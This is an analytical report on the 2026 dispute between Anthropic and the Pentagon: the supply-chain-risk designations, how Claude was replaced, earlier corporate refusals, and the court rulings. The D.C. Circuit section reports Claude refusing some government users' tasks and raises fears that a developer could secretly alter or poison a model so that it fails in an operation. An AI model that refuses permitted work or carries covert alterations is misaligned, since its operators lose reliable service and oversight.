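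On 24 February, Hegseth gave Amodei until 5:01 p.m. that Friday to agree or be designated a supply-chain risk. Altman began his own talks with the Department on 25 February, according to Metz's *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI*. The Department had already been negotiating with OpenAI about classified work, so this was probably when Altman became personally involved. Sources told Axios that the talks had sped up during the dispute with Anthropic.

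Altman argued against the designation in those talks. Metz reports that Altman told the Department the designation would have a chilling effect on its relations with the technology industry, and that OpenAI didn't want its models used for mass surveillance of Americans or with autonomous weapons either.

On the evening of Thursday 26 February, after Amodei had publicly refused, Altman told his staff in a memo that "this is an issue for the whole industry". He listed OpenAI's red lines, which included Anthropic's two, and said he would see whether the Department would agree to a deal that fitted them. He planned more meetings with his safety teams on Friday before deciding what to do. Axios thought that if Google and others followed, the Department would find it much harder to replace Claude.

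In the terms of Cason and Mui's experiment, OpenAI was the beneficiary, and Altman's statement was the message that mattered most. But it was a weak promise, because he said which limits he wanted without saying that he would turn down a contract if Anthropic couldn't get the same terms.

According to *U.S. Dept. of War Dismisses Anthropic, Embraces OpenAI*, just before 1 p.m. on Friday, about four hours before the deadline, Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation at 5:14 p.m., thirteen minutes after the deadline. Altman announced OpenAI's agreement a few hours later.

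That article also seems to place OpenAI's signature within hours of Hegseth's Tuesday meeting with Amodei, which would mean Altman wrote his memo after signing. This is probably a mistake, because Metz and Semafor both put the agreement on Friday night, and Altman would have had little reason to ask in a memo whether a deal was possible if he already had one.

### Why the common line broke

By Thursday night, everyone knew that Anthropic had refused, so ignorance of the other companies' positions doesn't explain OpenAI's decision well. In the version of the model where companies see earlier choices and all value the limit, OpenAI and Google should then have refused too. OpenAI signed a day later, so at least one of that version's assumptions must have been wrong.

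OpenAI may have signed because xAI had already accepted, which left less of a limit to save. The contract may also have been worth more to OpenAI than the limit was, especially with its main rival leaving. Or OpenAI may have feared a penalty like the one the government had just threatened Anthropic with. Each of these reasons would have made signing attractive even if the companies had bargained together.

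OpenAI's account doesn't fit any of these explanations, because OpenAI says it never gave up the limits. Altman said on X that the Department "agrees with these principles, reflects them in law and policy", and that the agreement included them. If he was right, the companies still shared a limit on Friday night and disagreed only about how to write it down. How far he was right depends on the contract wording, which is mostly secret.

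Separate bargaining probably did the most damage here. Because Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated separately, neither could compare the Department's offers, and only the Department knew the terms of them all. If the companies had compared them, they might have found that they could both accept the same wording, or that OpenAI's wording was too weak.

Anthropic's behaviour doesn't fit the original numbers either. It refused when it knew a rival had accepted, which in the model would lose it 30 and achieve nothing. Its leaders may have thought Claude was too hard to replace for the threat to be serious. They may also have cared about what Claude did, whether or not the Department could get the same work from Grok. A company with that second motive will refuse even when its refusal protects nobody, so separate bargaining is much less effective against it.

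### Strategy or ordinary procurement

Much of what the Department did can be explained without any intention to divide the companies. It already had a separate contract with each of the four, and according to *U.S. Dept. of War Dismisses Anthropic, Embraces OpenAI*, the AI programme it launched in January required them to renegotiate those contracts. It also depended on a single company for classified work and was considering dropping that company, which an official told Axios would need "an orderly replacement". Any sensible buyer in that position would speed up its talks with the other suppliers.

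The official probably told reporters that the rivals were more flexible to put pressure on Anthropic, and may have exaggerated how close they were to signing. Buyers often do this. A homeowner who tells one builder that another has quoted less wants a better price, and usually has no view on whether builders should stick together. The official's prediction also came true, since OpenAI signed within two weeks and Google in late April.

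The best evidence of a wider purpose is one sentence in Axios, which reported that someone acknowledged the fight with Anthropic was a useful way to "set the tone" for talks with the other three companies. The wording leaves it unclear whether this person spoke for the Department or for Anthropic. If it was an official, at least one person on the government's side saw the dispute as a lesson for the other companies. That still wouldn't show that the government planned it that way, because the official may have noticed the benefit only after the dispute began.

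The penalty is harder to explain as ordinary procurement. Rozenshtein, the former Justice Department lawyer, told Metz that the correct response would have been "to just cancel the contract and walk away". Cancelling would have let the Department buy from someone else. Hegseth also told military contractors to have no commercial dealings with Anthropic. That order did not help the Department get a model, but it showed every other supplier what could happen if they refused.

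He may not have had the other suppliers in mind, however. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, told Metz that the Department seemed to dislike Anthropic's "general political vibe" and to want to destroy its business. Semafor traces the bad feeling to 2025, when Anthropic lobbied against a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI. Trump cut Anthropic off four hours before the deadline, which fits this explanation somewhat better than a bargaining strategy, because it removed part of the company's reason to sign. But a punishment can frighten other suppliers even if nobody intended it to.

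Defence officials gave Axios a simpler reason, which Michael also gave in public. They said a private company shouldn't dictate how the government uses AI for national security. By that explanation, they wanted the same standard from every company and had no need to play one against another.

The deal with OpenAI makes this harder to accept fully. Critics told Metz that the Department had given OpenAI an agreement it had refused to give Anthropic, which they took as a sign that the punishment was political. The deal also resembles the tactic in the theory, in which the bargainer gives one party better terms to break up the group. But OpenAI had accepted "all lawful purposes" and Anthropic hadn't, so the two weren't asking for quite the same thing. A Semafor commentary called Anthropic's predicament "a self-inflicted wound", partly because the company could have built its safeguards into the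 model, which the Department didn't seem to mind. OpenAI's request that every company get the same terms is also evidence against the idea that the Department had offered it better terms to split it from the others.

The Department's messages to the other companies could settle much of this. The emails that came out in court are from its talks with Anthropic, and no comparable record of its talks with OpenAI, Google or xAI seems to be public. If an official told Google that OpenAI had agreed when it hadn't, that would be good evidence that the Department deliberately tried to divide the companies.

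When Google signed in late April, it knew that xAI and OpenAI had accepted and that the government had punished Anthropic for refusing. In the model, a company in that position only loses by holding out. Google also reportedly got weaker terms than OpenAI. The Department may have seen no reason to be generous to Google after OpenAI signed, much as the sellers in Copenhagen offered very little to the second buyer once the first had signed. But Google had already given up its own ban on such uses, so it may simply have asked for less.

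## Does one company's refusal change what a government can do?

If a rival can do the work immediately, a company's refusal to profile the residents of Phoenix changes only who gets paid. But if the Department needs a year to get another model working, or the other model misses half the matches, the refusal delays the profiles or makes them less useful. The Department might offer the company better terms to avoid that.

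How much a refusal matters therefore depends on how long replacement takes and how good the substitute is. In 2026 the Department took about seven months to replace Claude, but it kept using Claude for much of that time.

### Seven months to replace Claude

In February, an official who was considering dropping Anthropic admitted to Axios that the military would struggle to replace Claude quickly. On 27 February, Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) pointed to another difficulty, reporting that OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that day he shared Anthropic's red lines. OpenAI signed an agreement with the military that evening, which removed this second difficulty.

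The technical problems took longer to solve. The military used Claude in Palantir's Maven Smart System, a platform that gathers battlefield data and helps officers identify targets. Reuters found that some of Maven's prompts and workflows had been built with Claude (*Pentagon informed Anthropic it is a supply chain risk, official says*, carried by The Straits Times). A prompt that gets one model to list every truck in a set of field reports may lead another to skip a few, so engineers have to rewrite and retest the prompts when they change models.

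Trump gave the Department six months, until late August. In early March, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the Department was relying on Claude to support operations in Iran, probably for intelligence analysis and planning. On 23 March, Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026) said that the Pentagon was making Maven a "program of record", a status that eases adoption across the military, even though Maven still used Claude. In June the Department was still testing replacements from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

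On 10 September, two weeks after the six months ran out, Michael said about 90% of the classified work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month. He told Vincent and other reporters that Palantir's work on Maven had moved "months ago". The BBC reported on 5 October that the Department had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", including in Maven, but its sources reportedly said Claude was still in Maven as late as the end of September. If those sources were right, Michael was wrong about Maven or left out part of it.

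Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said on television on 11 October that Anthropic's AI had "already been replaced" at the Pentagon. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports him saying that the change had no operational impact. Sankar has a commercial reason to say this, because Palantir sells customers the ability to switch models. Michael, who had led the fight with Anthropic and so also had a reason to praise the replacements, said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok faster than both. But the users may have been comparing new models with an old version of Claude that the Department was about to remove.

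One official told Vincent that they got as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. The official blamed the Department's GenAI.mil platform, where users couldn't build agents or connect a model to their email, so the comparison is weak evidence that the replacements are worse. There seems to be no public test of Claude against its replacements on military work.

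Some smaller contractors began switching away from Claude within days. An investor at J2 Ventures told CNBC that ten of the firm's companies had backed off using Claude for defence work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. He didn't say how long the switch would take.

### What Anthropic could withhold

The talks broke down the day before the Iran war began, when losing Claude would have hurt the Department most. But Anthropic had less bargaining power than this timing suggests, because it couldn't take back the model it had already delivered. In May, the company argued in court that it has no way to control its models once they are on classified systems, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

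Anthropic could have withheld new versions of Claude and its engineers' help, but Amodei offered to help with the transition instead. The Department could therefore keep using Claude while it prepared the substitutes. Anthropic's restrictions allowed intelligence analysis and operational planning, so the refusal barely interrupted them. At most, it could delay the two disputed uses, and only if the Department wanted them.

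### The exception for Mythos

In April, less than two months after the blacklisting, parts of the government wanted Anthropic's newest model, Mythos Preview, which was especially good at finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic was releasing it only to a select group. The NSA, which is part of the Department, was already using it, two sources told Axios. The White House was discussing its use across the federal government. Even officials who disliked Anthropic conceded that its tools could help national security, or harm it in the wrong hands, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

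Amodei discussed Mythos at the White House with Trump's chief of staff and the Treasury secretary. A few days later, Trump said that Anthropic was "shaping up" and that a deal with the Pentagon was "possible", according to The Next Web's *Trump says Anthropic Pentagon deal is ‘possible’*.

Michael said Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk but called Mythos a "separate national security moment" (quoted in Futurism's *Myth or Mythos*). His distinction makes sense if the risk comes from Anthropic's terms, because an agency that uses Mythos to fix its own software wouldn't run into either exception. It makes less sense if the risk is that Anthropic might tamper with its models, as the Department had suggested in court. A supplier that might sabotage a targeting system could also sabotage a program that looks for flaws in government software.

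Mythos is the best evidence that the government may still want to work with a company that has refused it something. When officials had no good substitute, they dealt with Anthropic despite the designation. But Anthropic doesn't seem to have won better terms from the Department. In June the government reportedly put export controls on two of Anthropic's newer models for 18 days, and in November Michael was still calling the company a risk.

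Nobody has published the terms on which the NSA used Mythos. The NSA intercepts communications, so it matters whether Anthropic's ban on mass domestic surveillance applied to that use. The reports mention only the government's cybersecurity needs.

### Whether either disputed use has taken place

There seems to be no public evidence that the Department has used any company's model for mass domestic surveillance or to run a fully autonomous weapon. In an interview on the night of the blacklisting, Amodei said Anthropic had no evidence of the military running into either exception, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO says he's sticking to AI "red lines"*. Michael had told the network a day earlier that "you have to trust your military to do the right thing".

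The prompts and most of the contracts are secret, so the lack of public evidence isn't very reassuring. In November, Michael told CNBC that the Department wasn't using Claude for "those things that they refuse to do", according to Freedom Bunker. He didn't say whether it was using another company's model for them.

The Department did apparently want to keep one of the options open. A source in Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) said Michael was on the phone offering Anthropic a deal when Hegseth announced the designation. According to the source, the deal would have required Anthropic to allow the collection or analysis of Americans' location, web browsing and financial data bought from brokers. This is one anonymous account, and the Department could have wanted permission without having a program ready. Still, it seems unlikely to have insisted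 on a permission it was sure it would never use.

The closest public evidence on weapons is about targeting. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day used to take 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. That is about 14 seconds of planning per strike, although officers may spend longer approving each one. He denies that AI picks the targets.

Bloomberg reported in September that some staff at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had relied too heavily on Maven's AI before the strike on the school in Minab. Sankar called that account inaccurate and thought human error was likely, according to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*. Either way, Anthropic's exceptions wouldn't have covered the strike, as Amodei acknowledged in June. Replacing Claude also didn't slow this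 kind of planning.

If the Department never wanted either disputed use, Anthropic's refusal prevented nothing. If it wanted one and another supplier now provides it, the refusal delayed that use by a few months at most. The refusal would have prevented more only if the replacement suppliers' terms or safeguards are also stopping the Department, and the public record doesn't show whether they are.

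### Google and Project Maven

Palantir's Maven system grew out of a project that Google left. The Department started Project Maven in 2017 to find people, vehicles and other objects in drone video, and Google was a subcontractor. After Google's role became public in March 2018, thousands of its employees signed a protest letter. In June, Google told its staff it wouldn't renew the contract when it ended in March 2019.

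The Department therefore had about nine months to make other arrangements. Nolan names Amazon and Microsoft as the replacements, while other reports point to Palantir. The Intercept reported in 2019 that an unnamed company taking over the work would run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud service. If so, Google stopped supplying specialised AI for the project but still supplied some of the computers.

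People also disagree about what Google had refused. The company said its software flagged images for people to review and was for non-offensive uses. Its critics replied that finding a truck in drone video is a step towards bombing it.

The project continued, but Google adopted AI principles that ruled out weapons. It cited them later in 2018 when it declined to bid for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. By the end of 2022 it had a share of that contract's successor, and in 2025 it dropped the weapons ban.

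The Department's advisers also began work on ethical principles for military AI in 2018, and the Department adopted a set in 2020. The protest at Google may have encouraged this, but the Department had other reasons to write them.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025, The Guardian reported with two partner outlets that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence agency, was storing huge numbers of recorded Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft had said in May that it had found no evidence of the Israeli military using its technology to harm people in Gaza. After the report, it ordered another review, and on 25 September it cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

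The data had probably left Microsoft's servers by then. The Guardian's sources said that Unit 8200 moved it out of the company's data centre in the Netherlands within days of the August report and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. Amazon didn't confirm this. An Israeli official said anonymously that Microsoft's decision wouldn't damage the military's operational capabilities.

The Israeli military denied that Microsoft stored or processed its data. Microsoft said its review supported parts of the reporting, though it had looked at its own business records and not at the military's files. So Microsoft acted because journalists had told it what the military was doing. Its decision stopped its own involvement, but there was no clear sign that the surveillance had stopped.

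### Qwest and the NSA

Qwest was a telephone company with about 14 million local customers in 14 western and midwestern states. USA Today reported in 2006 that AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth had given the NSA records of their customers' calls after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that Qwest had refused. According to the newspaper's sources, Qwest asked the NSA to take the request to the secret court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance, and the NSA declined.

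Another cloud company can store the same recordings as Microsoft, but only Qwest had a full set of its customers' local call records. AT&T would have records of calls between its customers and Qwest's, but not of a call between two Qwest customers in Denver. Qwest's refusal therefore left a gap in the NSA's database, even though the other carriers had reportedly complied.

Parts of this story are disputed. Verizon and BellSouth denied the report about them, and USA Today later said it couldn't confirm that they had contracted with the NSA to provide the records. Qwest's former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, claimed that the NSA had approached him in February 2001, before the attacks, and had later denied Qwest work because he refused. He made this claim while defending himself against insider trading charges, and a jury convicted him of insider trading in 2007. No court fully tested the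 claim in public.

Qwest's refusal didn't stop the wider program. From 2006, the secret court ordered carriers to hand over call records, which made refusing much harder. It is unclear whether the orders covered Qwest. In 2008, Congress gave legal immunity to companies that had helped. It ended the bulk collection in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden leaked one of the court's orders.

| Who refused | Who replaced them | How fast | What changed | What is contested |
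|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven (2018) | Amazon, Microsoft or Palantir, depending on the account | Within the nine months left on the contract | Google avoided weapons work for some years. The project continued | Who took over, and whether the work was for attacks |
| Microsoft, Unit 8200 (2025) | Reportedly Amazon | The data reportedly moved before Microsoft acted | Microsoft stopped supplying some services | Whether Amazon took the data, and what Microsoft had stored |
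| Qwest, NSA call records (2001) | Nobody could fully replace Qwest's own records | No quick replacement | The NSA's database had a gap. The program continued | Which other carriers took part, when the NSA first asked, and whether it retaliated |
| Anthropic, the two disputed uses (2026) | OpenAI, Google, xAI and open-weight models | About seven months | The Department stopped relying on one supplier | Whether Claude's replacements are as good, and whether either use has taken place |

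### Why the next replacement should be easier

Michael said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, regardless of any dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon has since signed agreements with other suppliers, and Sankar said people who build applications on Palantir's platform now choose which model to use. If one supplier refuses to allow a particular use, they can try another model without changing the databases, maps and permissions around it.

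Switching models still takes work, because each one needs its own tests and may need its own prompts. But the Department has now done much of this work for several models. Replacing Claude took seven months partly because the Department had built so much around one supplier. If OpenAI refused a request next year, Google's and xAI's models would presumably already be running on the same system.

Open-weight models reduce the developer's power further. The customer runs its own copy, so the developer can't switch the model off or force an update. The customer can also train the model to refuse fewer requests. Sankar said the Department already uses Nvidia's Nemotron, an open-weight model, and Michael called such models an important new "vector" for the Pentagon, according to Stocktwits' *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic’s Mythos A ‘National Security Moment’*.

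A licence can still forbid military uses, but enforcing the ban is difficult. In 2024, Reuters found that researchers linked to the Chinese army had used Meta's Llama, an open-weight model, to build a tool for military intelligence. Meta's terms banned military use at the time. The company said the use was unauthorised, but it could not take the model back.

Open-weight models have generally been less capable than the best closed ones, and the Department would have to test and maintain them with less help. That may not matter much for surveillance, because matching a phone with the address where it is kept overnight doesn't require the best model. The government's interest in Mythos suggests that a developer keeps more bargaining power when the work requires the best model, such as finding unknown software flaws.

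### Delay, publicity and precedent

A refusal might still matter if it delays something harmful. If an agency would have run a surveillance program for ten years, a seven-month delay removes only about 6% of that time. But Congress may find the program easier to ban before it exists, because no agency has yet hired staff for it or credited it with stopping an attack. Anthropic's refusal may have given lawmakers more time, but by early December they had banned neither disputed use.

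Publicity has worked better, at least on contract terms. On 27 February, the Department reportedly insisted that Anthropic allow the analysis of purchased data about Americans. Within days, after heavy public criticism of OpenAI's deal, the Department accepted a sentence in OpenAI's contract that forbids deliberately tracking Americans with such data. OpenAI had to ask for the change, so Anthropic's refusal doesn't deserve all the credit, but it had drawn attention to the subject.

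The improvement didn't spread far, since Google reportedly accepted weaker wording two months later. Anthropic had also refused in public, which not every company can do. Qwest's refusal stayed secret for more than four years, so voters and Congress couldn't react to it.

A refusal can also set an example for other companies. Google's exit from Maven showed employees that they could change their company's policy, and in 2026 hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees tried to do the same. Both companies signed agreements anyway, and the government's treatment of Anthropic gave other suppliers a reason not to object.

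The Department also learned from the dispute. In May, Michael called it irresponsible to rely on a single partner, and by October the Department had at least three suppliers and an open-weight model to choose from. If a company refuses the same uses next year, it will probably delay the Department by much less than seven months.

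## What refusing and accepting cost the companies

Whether another company refuses the same uses will depend partly on how much refusing would cost it. Anthropic's contract was worth up to $200 million over two years, but the government also took or threatened measures that could have cost the company billions. By early December 2026, courts had struck down most of these measures and upheld one.

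### The government's measures and whom they bind

The mildest measure was to stop buying Claude. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in August that the Department is free to choose its AI supplier. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a summary of the Washington lawsuit, reports that the Department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, but the government argued to Lin over the summer that the company had not yet lost its federal contracts.

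On 24 February, Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have let him declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. He never did, but the threat later hurt the government in court. In the same meeting, he had threatened to declare Anthropic a danger to national security, and a government that expected sabotage from a supplier would be unlikely to force it to keep supplying.

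Trump's order of 27 February bound every federal agency. Lin says Trump posted it at 3:47 p.m., a little over an hour before Anthropic's deadline. *U.S. Dept. of War Dismisses Anthropic, Embraces OpenAI* puts the post about four hours before the deadline, but probably used California time. Agencies with no part in the dispute obeyed at once. The government's personnel office blocked Claude that day, and the housing finance regulator announced it was ending all use of Anthropic's products. Someone at the State Department told colleagues to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". Trump also threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during the phase-out.

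Hegseth's post that afternoon went further because it bound private companies, barring every contractor, supplier and partner of the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. A company that makes engines for both fighter jets and airliners would have had to cancel even the Claude subscription used by the accounts office of its airliner business. Read literally, the order also covered Google and Amazon, which sell to the Department and which Anthropic listed as affiliates when it sued. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute gave Hegseth this power, though at a hearing in March they had refused to agree to an injunction against the order.

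The two formal designations are narrower. Section 3252, which Congress passed in 2010, lets the secretary keep a supplier out of the Department's national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, command and weapons. It doesn't let him cut a company off from civilian agencies, or from contractors whose work doesn't involve those systems.

The other designation rests on 41 U.S.C. §4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). After Hegseth used it, the Department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from Department systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Department work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The engine maker could therefore keep using Claude for its airliner work but not for its fighter contract.

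| Measure | Whom it binds | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of contracts | The Department and Anthropic | The Department may choose another supplier |
| Defense Production Act | Would have bound Anthropic to supply Claude | Hegseth threatened it but never used it |
| Trump's order | All federal agencies | Judge Lin barred the agencies she ruled against from carrying it out |
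| Hegseth's order to contractors | Every company that does business with the military | Judge Lin struck it down, and the government concedes that he had no authority for it |
| Section 3252 designation | The Department and suppliers to its national security systems | Judge Lin struck it down |
| FASCSA designation | The Department, and contractors in their work for it | The D.C. Circuit upheld it, and Anthropic's request for a rehearing appears to be pending |

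### Judge Lin's two rulings

Lin first intervened on 26 March, 27 days after the posts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* barred the agencies from carrying out Trump's order, Hegseth's order or the section 3252 designation until she had decided the case. It left the Department free to switch to another supplier by lawful means. In the accompanying opinion, quoted in Tillman's *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump’s Ban on Anthropic AI*, she wrote that the government's measures appeared "designed to punish" Anthropic.

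Lin ruled on the merits on 27 August. To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the measures. The government argued that statements about contract terms are not protected speech. Lin answered that Amodei had been arguing in public about how the government should use AI, which is a matter of public concern even when a contract is at stake. The government did not dispute that its measures would deter people from speaking.

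She relied largely on officials' own words as evidence of the motive. In his post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael wrote in his four-page memorandum, the only analysis behind the designation, that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The government then had to prove that it would have done the same to a company that refused quietly. Its best evidence is the ultimatum Hegseth gave two days before Amodei's public refusal. He said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk unless it accepted all lawful uses, and he apparently set no condition about what it said in public. Lin answered that the press had been covering the dispute since January, and that nobody at the Department was on record raising a supply-chain risk before then. The Department had also worked with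 Anthropic under the same restrictions for two years and given it a top-secret clearance.

Lin found another answer in the government's brief, which said the Department feared that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of what the contract allowed. If that was the real fear, signing would not have spared Anthropic the designation.

The ultimatum still fits her account poorly, because Hegseth probably would not have designated the company if Amodei had signed on 26 February. Her account is stronger on the wider measures, since banning Claude at the housing finance regulator did nothing to protect a weapon or a secret network. At one hearing she asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

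Lin also held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to reply before punishing it. Anthropic learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued. Lin thought a reply could have changed the outcome, because Michael's main fear was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic could have explained that it can't access a model it has delivered, and that the Department tests each new version before using it. The government no longer defends that fear, and by the summer it was arguing that Anthropic might poison a future version, which the Department would not have to install.

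The designation also failed under section 3252. The statute concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin took this to mean covert acts, not open insistence on contract terms. Hegseth also skipped required steps. He told Congress nothing about milder measures he had considered. The Department's rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. He dated it one business day after Hegseth announced the designation.

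Anthropic did not win everything. Lin rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also ruled for several agencies that had not joined in and, on one claim, for agencies that had taken only interim steps. She refused the government's request to delay her final order for seven days, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

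### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The judges in Washington had been less sympathetic from the start. In April they declined to suspend the FASCSA designation. They described the stakes for Anthropic as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted by MeriTalk, and weighed that against having judges manage how the Department obtains AI during a war.

On 25 September, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation. FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" should require a bad motive because the other items on the list all involve one. According to the National Law Review, the majority disagreed and held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks,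 whatever its reason for doing so.

This reading is very broad. Nearly every developer trains its models to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions on making nerve gas, and on the majority's view that is also manipulation. The Department would still have to find that the refusals endanger national security, but courts rarely question such findings.

The majority also thought Hegseth had good reason to worry about Claude in particular. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Katsas cited tasks Claude had refused to do for government users and a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred using Claude in an overseas operation. He reasoned that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so a critical defence system might "fail to engage" when the military needed it.

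Lin's findings suggest that these examples are weak. The refusals she discusses came from the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had told the Department that it did not object to Claude's use in what seems to be the same operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's commentary, adds that the government had already dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude after delivery.

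The majority has a better argument about future versions. Anthropic trains every new Claude, and the Department can't test a model in every situation that might come up in a war. A model that passes a thousand trials might still refuse in the next one, perhaps because a request to track incoming drones resembles something Anthropic trained it to decline. The risk is real, but other developers' models pose it too, and Lin noted that the government had conceded that it applies to the technology itself.

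Katsas rejected both constitutional claims. He wrote that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Department considered essential, not for its views on AI policy. He also found that Anthropic had received fair process, because the Department promptly told it about the exclusion and let it contest the decision afterwards. Anthropic contested the designation, and the Department replied around the beginning of June, three months after imposing it, but did not lift it.

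The Department had taken some required steps late or not at all. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic's petition quotes the majority as holding that this was harmless because an earlier hearing "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. Lin had rejected much the same argument a month before, since even a determined secretary might change his mind if he learned he had misunderstood the technology. Her view is more persuasive, because the majority's reasoning weakens a company's complaint that an official refused to listen if he had firmly made up his mind.

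Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read FASCSA as a law against threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not against an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. She warned that a contractor will have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

### How both rulings can stand

The two courts were reviewing different actions under different statutes. Section 3252 requires an adversary, while FASCSA covers any person. Both readings could be right, in which case Anthropic falls under FASCSA but not Section 3252.

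Anthropic had to sue in two courts because FASCSA sends challenges straight to the D.C. Circuit, as Hickey (2026) explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*. Neither court can overrule the other. Lin's judgment doesn't affect the FASCSA designation, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling doesn't restore Trump's order, Hegseth's order to contractors or the section 3252 designation.

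The constitutional findings are harder to reconcile. The government may have had a legitimate reason to keep Claude out of military systems and also wanted revenge when it banned Claude everywhere else, which would explain part of the difference. But Lin found that the section 3252 designation was itself retaliation, and Hegseth signed both designations on about the same day, over the same dispute. A higher court may eventually have to decide which account of his motive is right.

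On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. Foretek (2026), in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta, former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the company. The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad importance, according to Foretek. That claim is surprising, because Anthropic is the first American company to receive such a designation. The court appears not to have ruled by early December.

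The government's appeal against the March injunction was also still open in October. The Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from California, had put it on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. It is less clear whether the government has appealed Lin's August judgment. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) reported no known further action in that case as of 12 October, two weeks before the usual deadline.

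### The June export controls

In June the government briefly restricted two of Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, reportedly through Commerce Department export controls imposed on 12 June and lifted on 30 June. Constantin writes that Indian developers lost access to both models overnight.

No source seems to tie the controls to the dispute, although the timing looks suspicious. The White House had issued its memorandum against suppliers' restrictions on 5 June, and Anthropic had asked Lin for a final judgment on 10 June. Constantin mentions the controls in an article about the litigation, but only as another way to lose access to a model. In August, Lin reviewed the government's treatment of Anthropic in detail and did not count the controls as retaliation.

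The controls also have an obvious alternative explanation. An earlier Mythos model was unusually good at finding flaws in software, and a government might well want to keep its successors from foreign users whatever it thought of Anthropic. The controls harmed the company and its customers, but without better evidence they shouldn't be counted as a consequence of refusing.

### What Anthropic lost and gained

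Anthropic's largest loss figure is a forecast from its finance chief, who told the court that if the designation and related restrictions took full effect, the company would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its 2026 revenue overall. Its contract with the Department was worth at most about $100 million a year, so nearly all the forecast loss would have come from other customers.

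Six months later, some accounts described the forecast loss as one that had already happened. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that, according to the company, the designation "has cost it billions of dollars in lost business". Some of that loss is surely real, because the FASCSA designation has applied since March. But Lin's injunction blocked the widest measures after four weeks, and there seems to be no independent count of the losses.

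The smaller losses in Lin's order are easier to believe, partly because the government did not dispute them. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the government's measures. One partner, with a contract worth several million dollars a year, replaced Claude with a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with weapons. Law firms advised military contractors to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic.

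Some of those contractors also had to certify that they did not use Claude, rebuild internal tools around another model and remove Claude from the software that drafted their bids, according to a law firm's account on Mondaq (2026). After Lin's August ruling, the same firm told contractors that the designation was no longer in effect, but that was true only of the section 3252 designation. A contractor that relied on this advice and put Claude back into its defence work would have broken the FASCSA order.

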